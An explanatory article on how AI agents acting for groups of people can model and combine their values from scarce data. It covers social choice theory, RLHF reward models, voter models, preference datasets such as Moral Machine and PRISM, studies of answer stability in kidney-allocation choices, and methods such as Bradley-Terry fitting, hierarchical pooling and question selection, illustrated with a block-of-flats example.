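# Scarce Data on Human Values and Collective Decisions by AI Agents

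## What does it take for an AI agent to act on the values of many people?

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses and carries out actions on its own, within limits its owner sets. Many agents serve a single user, but others act for a group whose members want different things. The designers of these group agents draw on three fields. Psychology studies the values people hold, machine learning offers ways to predict a person's choices from a sample of earlier ones, and social choice theory, a field between economics and mathematics, studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. There is hardly ever a record of what each person values in the task at hand, and every known way of combining preferences has serious drawbacks.

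Suppose the owner of a block of flats with nine residents has installed an AI agent to run the heating, let visitors in and allot the shared rooms. A night nurse sleeps until three in the afternoon. A retired man is at home all day and feels the cold, while a student can barely pay his share of the gas bill. One resident has been burgled and wants the agent to check every caller, but her neighbour teaches the piano and has a dozen pupils arriving on a Saturday. When they moved in, all nine filled in a short form about room temperature and quiet hours. Several times a day, the agent has to decide things nobody asked them about, such as whether to open the door to a courier at six in the morning or whether a wake in the common room should take precedence over a children's party.

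An agent's stakeholders are the people on whose behalf it acts or whom its actions affect. Here they include the residents and the piano pupils, who live elsewhere. They also include a baby in the building, who is affected by the heating but cannot fill in a form. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) start from the whole population that an AI system will affect, and add that some members, such as small children, might need other people to represent them.

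### Values, preferences and utilities

A value is a general aim, such as safety, thrift or hospitality, that a person treats as a reason for choosing. In *Understanding values*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022) stresses that values apply beyond particular actions and situations, which distinguishes them from norms and attitudes. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) gives the example of honesty, which can matter at work, in sport, in politics and among friends. This generality appeals to anyone building an agent because a few aims per resident might cover thousands of decisions that no resident foresaw.

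People also rank their values. According to Schwartz, the trade-off among relevant values guides what a person does. A person's value system is the relative importance they give to different values. The burgled resident puts safety above hospitality and the piano teacher does the reverse, though each would endorse both.

An agent may know that someone cares most about safety and still not know whether to open the door. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) treat a value as only a label until someone grounds it in a domain by saying which options there serve it better than others. They then score an option for a person by rating it on each value, multiplying each rating by the weight the person gives that value, and adding the results. In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues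 (2026) give an example in which four friends who care about power, tradition and safety choose between a private car and car sharing. One of them, a poor driver by his own account, rates the private car 6, 3 and 3 on those values and car sharing 2, 5 and 5. His weights are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, so the private car scores 3.6 and car sharing scores 4.4. If he kept his ratings but used another friend's weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the private car would score higher, by 4.5 to 3.5.

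People's ratings differ as much as their weights do. That other friend gives the private car only 2 for power, while the poor driver gives it 6. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that people in one society mostly agree on what a value means in a given domain and differ in how much weight they give it, while Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues also let each person interpret values differently. For the block of flats, the second assumption seems less likely to be wrong, because the burgled resident thinks a safe building is one with a locked door, while the retired man may think it is one where a neighbour can get in if he falls.

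A preference is narrower than a value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines it as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "this person prefers X to Y". For example, the retired man prefers 22 degrees to 19. Preferences can have gaps, and the entry distinguishes three kinds: those that reflection would close in exactly one way, those that it could close in several ways, and those that nothing closes because the person cannot weigh the options against each other. This matters for an agent short of data, because a resident who has never thought about early couriers may have a view that one question would bring out, or may have no settled view to find.

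Utility is a number for how good an option is for a person, or according to that person. Sometimes the number shows only the order of preference. If the student prefers 19 degrees to 22, utilities of 2 and 1 record this as well as 200 and 1 do. To record that the retired man suffers at 19 degrees while the nurse barely notices, the numbers must also show the strength of preference. The usual way to measure strength, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, uses gambles. If the retired man finds 20 degrees for certain exactly as good as a coin toss between 22 and 18, his utility for 20 is halfway between his utilities for 22 and 18. This method compares differences within one person's scale, but by itself it gives no unit for comparing his discomfort with the student's gas bill.

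Few residents would sit through many questions about coin tosses, so researchers often collect pairwise comparisons, in which a person says which of two options they prefer. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues record each answer as 1 or 0, or as 0.5 for a tie. Each answer takes seconds to give, but it doesn't show how strongly the person prefers one option to the other.

The agent also needs an aggregation rule and a policy. An aggregation rule is a procedure that takes many people's preferences or utilities and returns one collective choice or ranking. A policy specifies what the agent should do in every situation it may meet. For example, it might include the instruction "if someone rings after ten at night and no resident has announced a guest, call the flat before opening."

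### From a list of values to an action

*Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) divides finding out what a group values into three steps. An agent, or the people running it, must identify which values matter in the context, estimate how each stakeholder ranks them, and aggregate the individual value systems into a collective one. The paper sets out a research programme and reports no experiment, but later work, including that of Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues, has adopted the same three steps.

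Identification goes wrong when the list of values is incomplete. Liscio and colleagues consider psychologists' and ethicists' general lists too generic for practical use, and point out that experts compiled them without the stakeholders. A list that includes "security" and "tradition" could easily leave out daytime quiet, which the nurse cares about more than anything else in the building. Closer study helps. One project they cite identified the values of users of a smart home energy system by observing how people experience their homes, but such methods usually reach few people.

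Estimating each person's priorities is difficult, even by asking directly. Liscio and colleagues argue that direct questions about values often draw incomplete and hypothetical answers that do not match what people do. Behaviour is also ambiguous. A resident who turns her radiator down may be saving money or worrying about the climate, or her flat may already be warm because it is above the boiler. They therefore propose that agents consider people's stated reasons along with their actions. Priorities also shift with context. Someone who generally puts freedom above safety may reverse the order during a pandemic, so an estimate from one setting can be wrong in another.

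Aggregating people's values can produce a result that suits nobody. If four residents want an open building and five want a tightly secured one, a compromise may suit none of the nine. Liscio and colleagues suggest computing several consensuses where people fall into clusters, and Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues build a method for doing so. This is sensible for some purposes, but it helps less with decisions about the front door, which all the residents have to share.

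Errors at these steps can be hard to tell apart. Liscio and colleagues give the example of Amber, a stakeholder in an online consultation on pandemic rules, whose estimated value system differs greatly from the collective one. The list of values may have omitted something she cares about, the software may have misread her behaviour, or the values may have been aggregated wrongly. She may also simply disagree with the majority, in which case her value system needs no correction. Each explanation calls for a different response, so the agent in the example has to ask Amber questions to find out which is right.

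Even a perfect collective value system only ranks aims, so the agent must still choose an action. This fourth step has its own difficulties. An agent often has few voters and a great many options, the reverse of an election, as *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems* (Greene, Rossi and colleagues, 2016) observes. Ten temperature settings, four rules for the door and five uses of the common room already make 200 combinations for nine residents. These choices also depend on one another, since the retired man might accept a cooler flat if he could sit in a warm common room. The paper also raises the concern that combining preferences alone may produce outcomes that violate ethical principles or safety constraints; here, eight residents could agree to save gas by cutting off the ninth.

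Chatbot makers usually turn people's judgments into a policy with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the basic version, as Conitzer and colleagues describe it, people compare a language model's two outputs for the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Engineers then fit a reward model, typically a neural network, that scores outputs so that the scores predict people's choices. Under the standard assumption, a person is equally likely to pick either of two outputs with equal scores, and has about a 73 per cent chance of picking an output that leads by one point. A learning algorithm then adjusts the chatbot's policy so that its outputs earn high scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the choices determine only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would fit the data equally well. *From Approximation to Emergence*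 (2026) describes the reward model as a proxy and adds that cases nobody compared become important once training optimises a policy against it. If residents had compared only heating settings between 18 and 22 degrees, a heating agent's reward model might give 30 degrees a higher score than any of those settings, and the agent would act on that score.

This method has no separate step for deciding how much each person's values count. Conitzer and colleagues argue that when the comparisons come from diverse people, fitting one reward model to all of them already aggregates their preferences, in a way that is opaque or flawed. Suppose the student answered 200 comparisons and the nurse ten. A model fitted with equal weight on every answer would lean towards the student's preferences, although nobody decided that his should count twenty times as much.

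### Letting models of people vote

The alternative is to build a separate model for each person and combine the results with an explicit rule. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) presents a system of this general kind for driverless cars. It credits Greene and colleagues with first connecting ethical decisions by machines to computational social choice, the branch of computer science that studies collective decisions. Greene's group asked how ethical principles could enter a collective decision alongside preferences, for instance as the preferences of an extra, "dummy" participant, but did not propose that models should vote.

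The voting proposal comes from half a sentence in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2017). People disagree about which factors matter morally, and even more about which matters most. A designer could adopt the values of one person or group, use only the values that everybody shares, or let "our models of multiple people's moral values vote over the relevant alternatives". Adopting one group's values ignores the other residents. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that the values all people share, such as justice or welfare, are too abstract to serve as a working objective. All nine residents want a fair and pleasant building, but that doesn't settle what the agent should do about the courier outside.

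A voter model is a statistical model that predicts how one person would rank options they were never asked about. With nine of these models, the agent could hold a vote at six in the morning, when nobody is awake to ask. Conitzer and colleagues even hoped that the result might be morally better than any single person's judgment, because individual people's idiosyncratic mistakes would cancel out. But averaging does not remove errors that most people make in the same direction, and the same paper notes that two descriptions of one dilemma can produce consistently different answers.

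Two obstacles remain, and later work on the proposal mostly tries to overcome one or the other. The first is a lack of data. Nine short forms about temperature and quiet hours are little basis for predicting anyone's view of couriers and wakes, and people's views on most other specific tasks are just as poorly documented. The second is that there is no neutral way to combine the models' predictions. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) considers it plausible that different aggregation methods will benefit different stakeholders, and warns that designers and owners may see their own values overrepresented. A rule that follows the majority may leave the retired man cold, while one that protects whoever is worst off may let him set everyone's gas bill, and in this building the landlord picks the rule. The lack of data makes that choice riskier, because a voter model's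 wrong guess about the retired man could do as much damage as a false report from him. Liscio and colleagues note that a single false report can change the outcome considerably when a rule depends on the person furthest from the consensus.

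## Why is there so little data on what people value in a given task?

One of the largest collections of moral choices for an AI system comes from the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a driverless car should save when it cannot save everyone. Noothigattu and colleagues, who built their voting system on these choices, report 18,254,285 pairwise comparisons from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 per person, all on one kind of accident. For most other tasks, including running a block of flats, nobody has collected anything comparable. More money would solve only part of the problem, because there are too many possible choices to ask about and people's answers depend on when and how researchers ask.

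### Too many options to compare

Suppose the agent in the block of flats makes ten yes-or-no decisions each evening, such as whether to lock the side door and whether to heat the common room. This gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible plans and 1,024 × 1,023 / 2 = 523,776 pairs of plans. A resident who answered 14 questions, the Moral Machine average, would cover less than 0.003 per cent of those pairs. An eleventh decision would double the number of plans and roughly quadruple the number of pairs.

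No resident could answer all 523,776 comparisons. In the larger study in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), people choosing between kidney patients took 8.5 seconds per comparison on average. At that pace, answering every comparison would take about 1,240 hours. A perfectly consistent resident could skip most of them, because preferring plan A to B and B to C implies preferring A to C. But an efficient sorting method would still need around 9,000 answers, which would take 21 hours.

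Researchers can reduce the number much further by assuming that each feature adds a fixed amount to a plan's appeal, so that ten weights fully describe a resident's preferences. But this assumption fails for the retired man if he would accept a cooler flat only when the common room is warm. The number of possible comparisons also grows quickly with small additions to the description. Boerstler and colleagues' first study described patients by four features with three possible values each, which gave 6,561 possible comparisons. Their second used five features, most with more than three values, which gave 5,760,000. Participants in these studies each answered at most 600 questions.

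When the options are pieces of text, nobody can list them all. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, call the set of possible chatbot replies effectively unbounded. A reward model therefore has to generalise from the replies people compared to replies they never saw. It also has to generalise to new prompts, and from the people who made the comparisons to the wider public.

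Even many comparisons can miss a value if the options don't differ on it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, but they can't show that preference if every candidate reply is secular. The researchers drew sets of four replies from each of 21 language models. On average, only 15 per cent of the sets included a reply that leaned towards traditional values, and 30 per cent included one that stressed economic and physical security. Asking a model to write four replies representing diverse values raised these shares to 60 and 53 per cent. A language model sorted the replies by value and agreed with 80 to 91 per cent of the researchers' own labels on a test set, but its errors would not easily explain such a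 wide gap.

### Priorities that change with the situation

A general survey of values could cover a person's main aims in a few dozen questions, but it may not capture what she values in a given task. Priorities shift with the situation, as in the pandemic example from Liscio and colleagues. If someone who usually puts freedom before safety had filled in a survey the year before the pandemic, an agent using her answers to set visiting rules for a hospital ward during the outbreak could rank the two in the wrong order. A survey from the middle of the pandemic might be just as misleading for an agent planning her holidays three years later. Her answers would be true in both surveys, but they alone would not show which decisions they applied to.

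A new task often needs new data. Liscio and colleagues report that critics fault value surveys for not tying people's priorities to a context, and add that people can often express their values only in concrete situations. Some designers provide the context by showing people photographs or videos of the setting, but this requires a human moderator, which limits how many people can take part. Other methods produce a list of values specific to one context, but in the one Liscio and colleagues discuss, a small group of experts draws up the list by reading what stakeholders have written.

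General data also become scarce quickly as the topic narrows. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) describes GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,088 questions from Pew Research Center polls and the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. Counting each question once for every country that answered it gives 28,763 entries. A subset called VITAL, limited to entries on health and the environment where people disagree, has 1,676, or about 6 per cent. Presumably far fewer cover the decisions an agent would have to make on a hospital ward.

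Each entry gives only the share of a country's respondents who chose each answer, so it doesn't show how one person's answers fit together. Dividing a country into groups is of limited help. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, point out that an estimate for people of one age band, gender and religion may rest on far fewer respondents than an estimate for one gender, and that people with similar backgrounds still differ. Even where individual answers exist, *PLURAL* (2026) describes them as too terse for preference learning. It used language models to turn the answers of 100 survey respondents from each of 20 countries into realistic scenarios with a preferred response, so the resulting preferences come partly from the models.

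### Answers that change when the question is repeated

People may give unreliable answers even when asked about exactly the right task. Liscio and colleagues are concerned that hypothetical answers do not match conduct. *Rushes* (Xu, Leandro and colleagues, 2026) lends this some support by citing a study of creative writing in which people's stated preferences often failed to predict their choices. Boerstler and colleagues tested the more basic requirement that a person give the same answer when asked the same moral question twice.

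They ran two studies on Prolific, an online service that recruits paid participants. In each question, participants read about two fictional patients and chose which should receive the only available kidney. The first study described the patients by decades of life they would gain, child dependants, past drinking and serious crimes. The second used years of life gained, elderly dependants, time on the waiting list, expected working hours and obesity. Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Every session included the same six questions, asked once per session in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of the features to make participants less likely to recognise the repeated questions.

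The researchers dropped everyone who gave fewer than 300 answers, which left 19 of 30 recruits in the first study and 52 of 82 in the second. Where nearly everyone agreed on who should get the kidney, people repeated their own answer about 99 per cent of the time. On the second study's three controversial pairs, they gave their more common answer only 86 to 88 per cent of the time on average. Someone who does so 86 per cent of the time has roughly a one-in-four chance of contradicting herself if she answers twice. Some people always gave the same answer on these pairs, while others split their answers evenly. Only five of the 52 never changed their answer to any of the six repeated questions.

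Carelessness doesn't seem to explain why people's answers changed. Answers that took at least nine seconds were no more stable than the rest, and on the controversial pairs people spent longer on the answers that broke with their usual choice (13.7 seconds on average against 9.1 for one pair). People changed their answers most often when the researchers' estimated weights gave the two patients nearly equal scores. Boerstler and colleagues point out that these difficult comparisons are the most informative about where a person draws the line, so unstable answers to them are a problem for anyone building a voter model.

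The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each session's answers and compared the models' predictions over all possible pairs of patients. In the second study, models of the same person's separate sessions agreed on 79.6 per cent of pairs on average, while models of two different people agreed on 73.4 per cent. The small gap may understate how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because the models of different people drew on all their sessions and so had far more data. A fairer benchmark is a simulated participant who always followed one fixed rule. Models of that participant's separate sessions agreed on only 88.6 per cent of pairs, so more than half of the real participants' disagreement with themselves might have arisen because one session gives a model too little data.

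Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, followed this up with a larger study. Five of the seven authors also worked on the first study, so it isn't an independent replication. They recruited 1,410 people through the survey company Qualtrics, described patients by eight features, and analysed the 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three of five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the question, and did so more often when more features conflicted. This instability made people harder to predict. Models trained on most of one person's answers and tested on the rest had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one.

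Some of these changes may be improvements. In interviews about kidney allocation, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) found four people who changed their minds about whether a feature mattered as they reasoned about it. One first said working hours should not count, then began to use them as a clue to the patient's quality of life after the transplant. Keswani and colleagues think an AI system should follow a considered change like this and ignore one caused by tiredness. But they add that a record of choices does not show why a person changed, even when it covers several sessions.

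Both studies cover a single type of decision over about two weeks. Boerstler and colleagues cite earlier work on dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, where 8 to 20 per cent of people reversed their answers, so reversals are not limited to decisions about kidneys. It is less clear whether the pattern holds for everyday matters such as heating. Most residents would probably answer consistently about whether to let in a stranger at midnight, but less consistently about a courier at six in the morning, which is the case the agent needs help with.

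### Who has the time, the knowledge and an invitation

Paying people to answer the questions costs little. At 8.5 seconds each, 600 kidney comparisons take under an hour and a half, which would cost about $17 at the $12 an hour that Keswani and colleagues paid. Keeping people coming back is harder. Of the 1,410 participants in Keswani and colleagues' study, 132 completed all five sessions and passed the attention checks. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, 29 of 82 people answered all 600 questions. Those who stay may also tire. Keswani and colleagues found that people with stable answers based their choices on fewer features as the sessions went on, perhaps from fatigue or perhaps because they had worked out what they cared about.

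Comparing chatbot replies takes more reading and more supervision. Zhang and colleagues built Community Alignment, a dataset of such comparisons from five countries. They paid annotators between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education. They also trained every annotator, tested their attention and had people audit the written explanations.

For some tasks, most people don't know enough to give a useful answer. Keswani and colleagues asked lay people their kidney questions and accept that medical professionals might choose differently. In the block of flats, everyone can say how warm they like to be, but few residents could judge whether to run an old boiler harder during a frost. An agent that consults only the residents who understand boilers will get better-informed answers, but from fewer people, and will learn less about what the others want.

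Many people never get the chance to say what they value. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many preference judgments come from a very small pool of annotators, some of them inside the organisation that builds the model. Quality checks can narrow the pool too. Boerstler and colleagues accepted only people who had completed at least 50 tasks on Prolific with an approval rating of at least 98 per cent, a sensible precaution that excludes anyone new to online surveys.

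A skewed sample can also become more skewed over time. *Whose Preferences?*, a set of slides from the Stanford course Machine Learning from Human Preferences, describes a hypothetical AI assistant that learns from academics who review papers. Its designers have it learn most from those who write the longest reviews, so it learns a lot from a professor with a light teaching load and little from a junior colleague who writes at midnight. The junior colleague finds the assistant unhelpful and uses it less, which leaves even less data from her. The same could happen in the block of flats, where the retired man would answer most of the agent's daytime messages while the nurse was asleep.

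A narrow sample does not always distort the result. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 people judged which of two actions was preferable in everyday scenarios, with ten people for each scenario, and all the recorded demographic groups leaned towards much the same traits. The researchers could check this only because they had collected demographic data. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) notes that public preference datasets rarely include detailed demographic information, so most of them cannot be checked in the same way.

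### Answers that nobody can trace to a person

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) note in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that developers typically collect comparisons without keeping any identifier for the person who made them. Answers from the same person then can't be linked, so there may be as little as one bit of information per person, which is the amount in a single choice between two equally likely answers.

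Suppose half the residents of a large building want it warm and half want it cool, while half want the front door locked and half want it open. If everyone who wants warmth also wants a locked door, a warm and locked building gives half the residents everything they want and the other half nothing. If the two preferences are unrelated, the same policy gives a quarter of them everything, half of them one of the two things they want, and a quarter nothing. To be fair, an agent would need to distinguish these cases, but the answers look the same in both once names are removed. Ge and colleagues prove that one comparison from each person can still be enough to estimate the average preference, though not how widely people differ.

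Attaching a random number to each person's answers would preserve the link without revealing a name, so this loss is much easier to avoid than the others. A long series of answers may still identify someone in a building of nine, though. Developers also lose information because they often give each prompt to only one annotator, so no two people judge the same pair of replies. When several people do judge the same pair, many developers keep only the majority's choice and treat the disagreement as noise, according to Halpern and colleagues.

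### What the main datasets cover

The table compares seven datasets. *The PRISM alignment dataset* describes PRISM, which links the backgrounds and stated preferences of 1,500 people from 75 countries to their ratings of live conversations with 21 language models. HH, an earlier dataset from the AI company Anthropic, contains comparisons of chatbot replies. The figures for HH, PRISM and Community Alignment come from Zhang and colleagues. The most recent dataset is *Rushes*, which Microsoft researchers published in July 2026. They invited people who test new features for Xbox, Microsoft's games console, to play six interactive stories and choose what should happen next.

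| Dataset | What people judged | People | Judgments | Judgments per person | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine | Whom a driverless car should save | 1,303,778 | 18,254,285 | About 14 on average | Ordinary driving and every other task |
| GlobalOpinionQA, from the World Values Survey and Pew polls | General questions on politics, religion, social norms and the environment | National totals only | 28,763 sets of national answer shares | Unknown | Individuals, and priorities within a particular task |
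| HH | Chatbot replies | 115 | 169,352 | About 1,470 on average, with no record of whose they are | Differences between people, and languages other than English |
| PRISM | Chatbot replies | 1,500 | 27,172 | Median 19 | Disagreement over the same prompt, and nearly all languages other than English |
| Community Alignment | Chatbot replies | 3,603 | 233,319 | Median 67 | People outside five countries, and actions as opposed to text |
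| Kidney choices collected by Keswani and colleagues | Which patient should get a kidney | 404 | Roughly 100,000 | 180 to 300 | Doctors' views, real allocations and other medical decisions |
| *Rushes* | What should happen next in a game's story | 8,167 | 44,226 | About 5 on average | Moral choices, and effects on anyone besides the player |

The datasets with the most people have few answers from each person. The kidney study has hundreds of answers from each person, but it covers a few hundred people and one narrow question. Community Alignment has more people than PRISM and more answers from each. It also has at least ten annotators for each of 2,582 prompts, which lets researchers see how people disagree over the same replies. But a preference for one chatbot reply over another is weak evidence of what a person would want an agent to do in a particular task, such as controlling their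 front door.

*Rushes* comes closest to recording how people act, because unpaid players chose for their own enjoyment and their choices had consequences in the story. Xu and colleagues used each player's earlier choices to predict the later ones, usually from four options. Always guessing the most popular option was right 36.4 per cent of the time, compared with 37.7 per cent for a method that looked for patterns across players' histories. GPT-5, a language model from 2025, was right 34.2 per cent of the time even with the player's history. Players' histories hardly improved the predictions, possibly because there were only about five choices per player, or because people play games on a whim.

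## How can one person's values be modelled from a few answers?

When answers are scarce, designers can learn more from each one by making assumptions about how people choose and what they have in common. The fewer answers a person gives, the more these assumptions determine what her voter model predicts.

### Scores and noisy answers

Most voter models are random utility models, which give each option a fixed score for a given person, then add or subtract a small random amount each time she considers it. She picks the option with the higher total. The random part, or noise, stands for whatever might make her answer differently tomorrow, such as tiredness or a misread word. Noise often changes her choice when the scores are close, but usually doesn't when they are far apart. This fits Boerstler and colleagues' finding that people changed their answers most often when the two patients had nearly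 equal estimated scores.

The best-known member of the family is the Bradley-Terry model, which Halpern and colleagues describe as the usual choice for training chatbots' reward models. It gives the probability that a person prefers option A to option B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

where d is A's score minus B's score and e is about 2.718. If A leads by three points, for example, the probability is 0.95.

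The Thurstone-Mosteller model, which Noothigattu and colleagues used for their driverless cars, differs from Bradley-Terry only in the kind of noise. It uses a normal distribution, or bell curve, whereas Bradley-Terry uses a slightly lopsided curve called the Gumbel distribution. A one-point lead then gives a probability of 0.84 instead of 0.73, but the size of a point is arbitrary, and after rescaling the two models make almost the same predictions. They differ most on easy questions, where Thurstone-Mosteller treats a surprising answer as much less likely. One careless click can therefore distort its fitted scores more.

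To fit either model, a computer looks for the scores that make the observed answers most likely. Suppose the piano teacher compares heating schedules A and B on 20 different days and picks B 11 times. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores give B a probability of 11/20, which puts B 0.2 points ahead. With many different pairs, the computer multiplies together the probabilities of all her answers and adjusts the scores until the product is as large as possible.

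### Describing options by their features

Separate scores for A and B reveal nothing about schedule C. Designers therefore describe each option by a few features and estimate how much weight the person gives to each. Suppose the piano teacher's utility for a schedule is

0.8 × warmth − 0.5 × cost

Schedule A has a warmth of 2 and a cost of 3, so it scores 1.6 − 1.5 = 0.1. Schedule B has a warmth of 1 and a cost of 1, so it scores 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. B scores 0.2 higher, so the model predicts that she will pick it with a probability of about 0.55. Schedule C, with a warmth of 3 and a cost of 2, scores 1.4 under the same weights. The model predicts that she will prefer C to B with a probability of about 0.75, although nobody has asked her about C.

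Each voter's weights have to be estimated from that voter's answers. Noothigattu and colleagues described each possible outcome of an accident by 23 features, including how many people of each type would die and whether they were crossing legally. Each voter's model therefore had 23 weights, but voters answered only about 14 questions on average. With fewer answers than weights, many sets of weights can fit one person's answers equally well. The researchers acknowledge that 14 answers may be too few for accurate voter models.

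The researchers used 20 simulated voters, each with ten weights, to test how much more answers improve the models. The fitted models chose the same winner from five options as the voters' true weights did in 84.3 per cent of tests after 30 comparisons per voter, and in 92.4 per cent after 100. These figures are for the group's choice, where individual errors can partly cancel out, and the simulated voters followed the model's assumptions exactly. For real people, the researchers cite a food-donation project in which many participants answered as many as 100 questions and the models predicted their comparisons with roughly 90 per cent accuracy.

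More answers don't help if the model lacks an important feature. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), a paper on robots that learn from people, points out that the choice of features limits which preferences a model can learn. If the descriptions of the heating schedules leave out boiler noise, the night nurse's answers may look random. Or, if the warmer schedules are also louder, the model may infer that she likes to be cold.

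### Borrowing from other people's answers

When a resident has answered only a few questions, other people's answers can help fill in the rest. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) does this with a hierarchical model, which estimates each person's weights and the distribution of weights across the group together. The model assumes that individual weights follow a bell curve around the group average. Suppose the group's average weight on cost is 0.5, but the student's few answers suggest 1.5. If the group average and his answers are equally precise sources of information, the model's estimate is 1.0. As he answers more questions, the estimate moves towards his own 1.5.

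The model also learns which weights are correlated. For example, Kim and colleagues expect a culture that highly values infants to highly value pregnancy too, so the model can use an answer about one to improve its estimate for the other.

The hierarchical model was tested on answers from 10,000 visitors to the Moral Machine website. Each person's first eight answers were used to fit the model and the next five to test it, with group sizes ranging from 4 to 128 people. The model's predictions steadily improved as the group grew, although it still had only eight answers from each person. A model that treated everyone separately didn't improve, because it couldn't use one person's answers to help predict another's. The hierarchical model also beat models that gave everyone the same weights, which suggests that fitting weights to each person's own eight answers improved the predictions.

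Pooling is riskiest for unusual people. The night nurse's wishes are far from the average, so a model with few answers from her will wrongly pull its estimate toward that average. Nine residents are also a very small pool, so the agent would probably need answers from other buildings, and those are useful only if the people there have similar priorities.

The features that matter in a chatbot reply are hard to list, so *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) uses a neural network to find them. During training, the network learns one set of features shared by everyone and separate weights for each person who supplied comparisons. For a new person, the computer keeps the features fixed and fits only that person's weights, which requires far fewer answers.

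The researchers tested the method on 500 simulated people who were not used in training. Each simulated person either liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a reply, such as its length or its number of adverbs. After ten answers from a new person, the model correctly predicted about 70 per cent of that person's choices. It adapted well after thirty answers, and further answers helped only slightly. Two language models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did no better than chance when given the same ten answers, though newer models might do better. Adjusting the final layer of an ordinary reward model to fit the new person didn't help either. That model had learned its features from everyone's answers without distinguishing who gave them, so its features probably didn't capture the properties on which people differ.

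Real people would be harder to predict than the simulated ones, who never changed their minds. In a more realistic test, Barreto and colleagues replaced the simulated people with existing reward models trained on real people's judgments. With 50 answers from each newcomer, their method matched or beat the simpler alternatives in most cases. But each of those reward models reflects the average opinion of a group, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work for one resident.

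The same paper also compares collecting many answers from a few people with collecting a few answers from many. It proves an upper limit on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error across the whole population. This limit falls toward zero as the number of people grows, roughly halving when that number quadruples, but it never reaches zero if the number of people is fixed, however many questions they answer. For a fixed number of answers, the limit is lowest when every answer comes from a different person. This favours recruiting many people to build the shared part of a model, but the agent would still need several answers from the nurse to learn her own weights.

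### Choosing the next question

An agent can also manage with fewer answers if it chooses its questions well. Suppose it already has good evidence that the retired man's weight on warmth is 0.8, but his weight on cost is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. It could offer him two schedules that cost the same, one of them two points warmer. He would pick the warmer one with a probability of 83 per cent under either weight, so his answer would reveal nothing about how much he cares about cost. If the warmer schedule also cost two points more, he would pick it with a probability of 65 per cent under the lower weight and 20 per cent under the higher one. Picking it would raise the probability that the lower weight is correct from 50 to about 77 per cent.

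The agent can repeat this calculation for every question it could ask and choose the one that should reduce its uncertainty the most. A question to which either answer seems equally likely isn't always the best choice, because the agent learns nothing from the man's answer if every plausible set of weights gives both answers the same probability. Useful questions still tend to be difficult, and people's answers to difficult questions are the least stable, so an agent may have to ask some of them twice.

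Changing the form of the question can also help. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* suggests leaving one detail blank and asking people to fill in the value that would make two patients equally deserving. In the flats, the agent could ask the retired man the most extra he would pay for a warmer flat. That one answer would give the ratio between his two weights. But the paper cites research on economic choices in which people's trade-offs depended on whether they filled in a value or chose between two options.

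Another possibility is to ask people about one feature at a time. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) starts from the hypothesis that a model learns more effectively when people say which features they prefer as well as which option. This doesn't work if people have no separate opinion about the features. The paper's example is someone who prefers a football to a basketball but doesn't otherwise care how a ball bounces.

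### Reasons and response times

People can make the same choice for different reasons. Most participants in the kidney allocation interviews in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* thought that time on the waiting list should count. Some took a long wait as a sign of urgent need, while others thought it fair for whoever had waited longest to go first. A model fitted to their choices might give waiting time the same weight for both groups, and would then mispredict one group's choice when a patient who had just joined the list was close to death.

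An agent could use written reasons to tell the two groups apart. Liscio and colleagues describe a method by Siebert and colleagues that estimates a person's value system from both their choices and their written reasons, giving priority to the values mentioned in the reasons. They also suggest that an agent ask why someone made a particular choice. If a resident turned her radiator down and wrote that the dry air was bad for her son's asthma, the agent would learn about a value that might not have been on its list.

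It is unclear how much this improves predictions, and people's accounts of their own reasoning can be unreliable. When the kidney interviewers asked participants how they decided, many instead gave the rule they would recommend as a policy. Participants could say which features mattered more to them, but not how much more.

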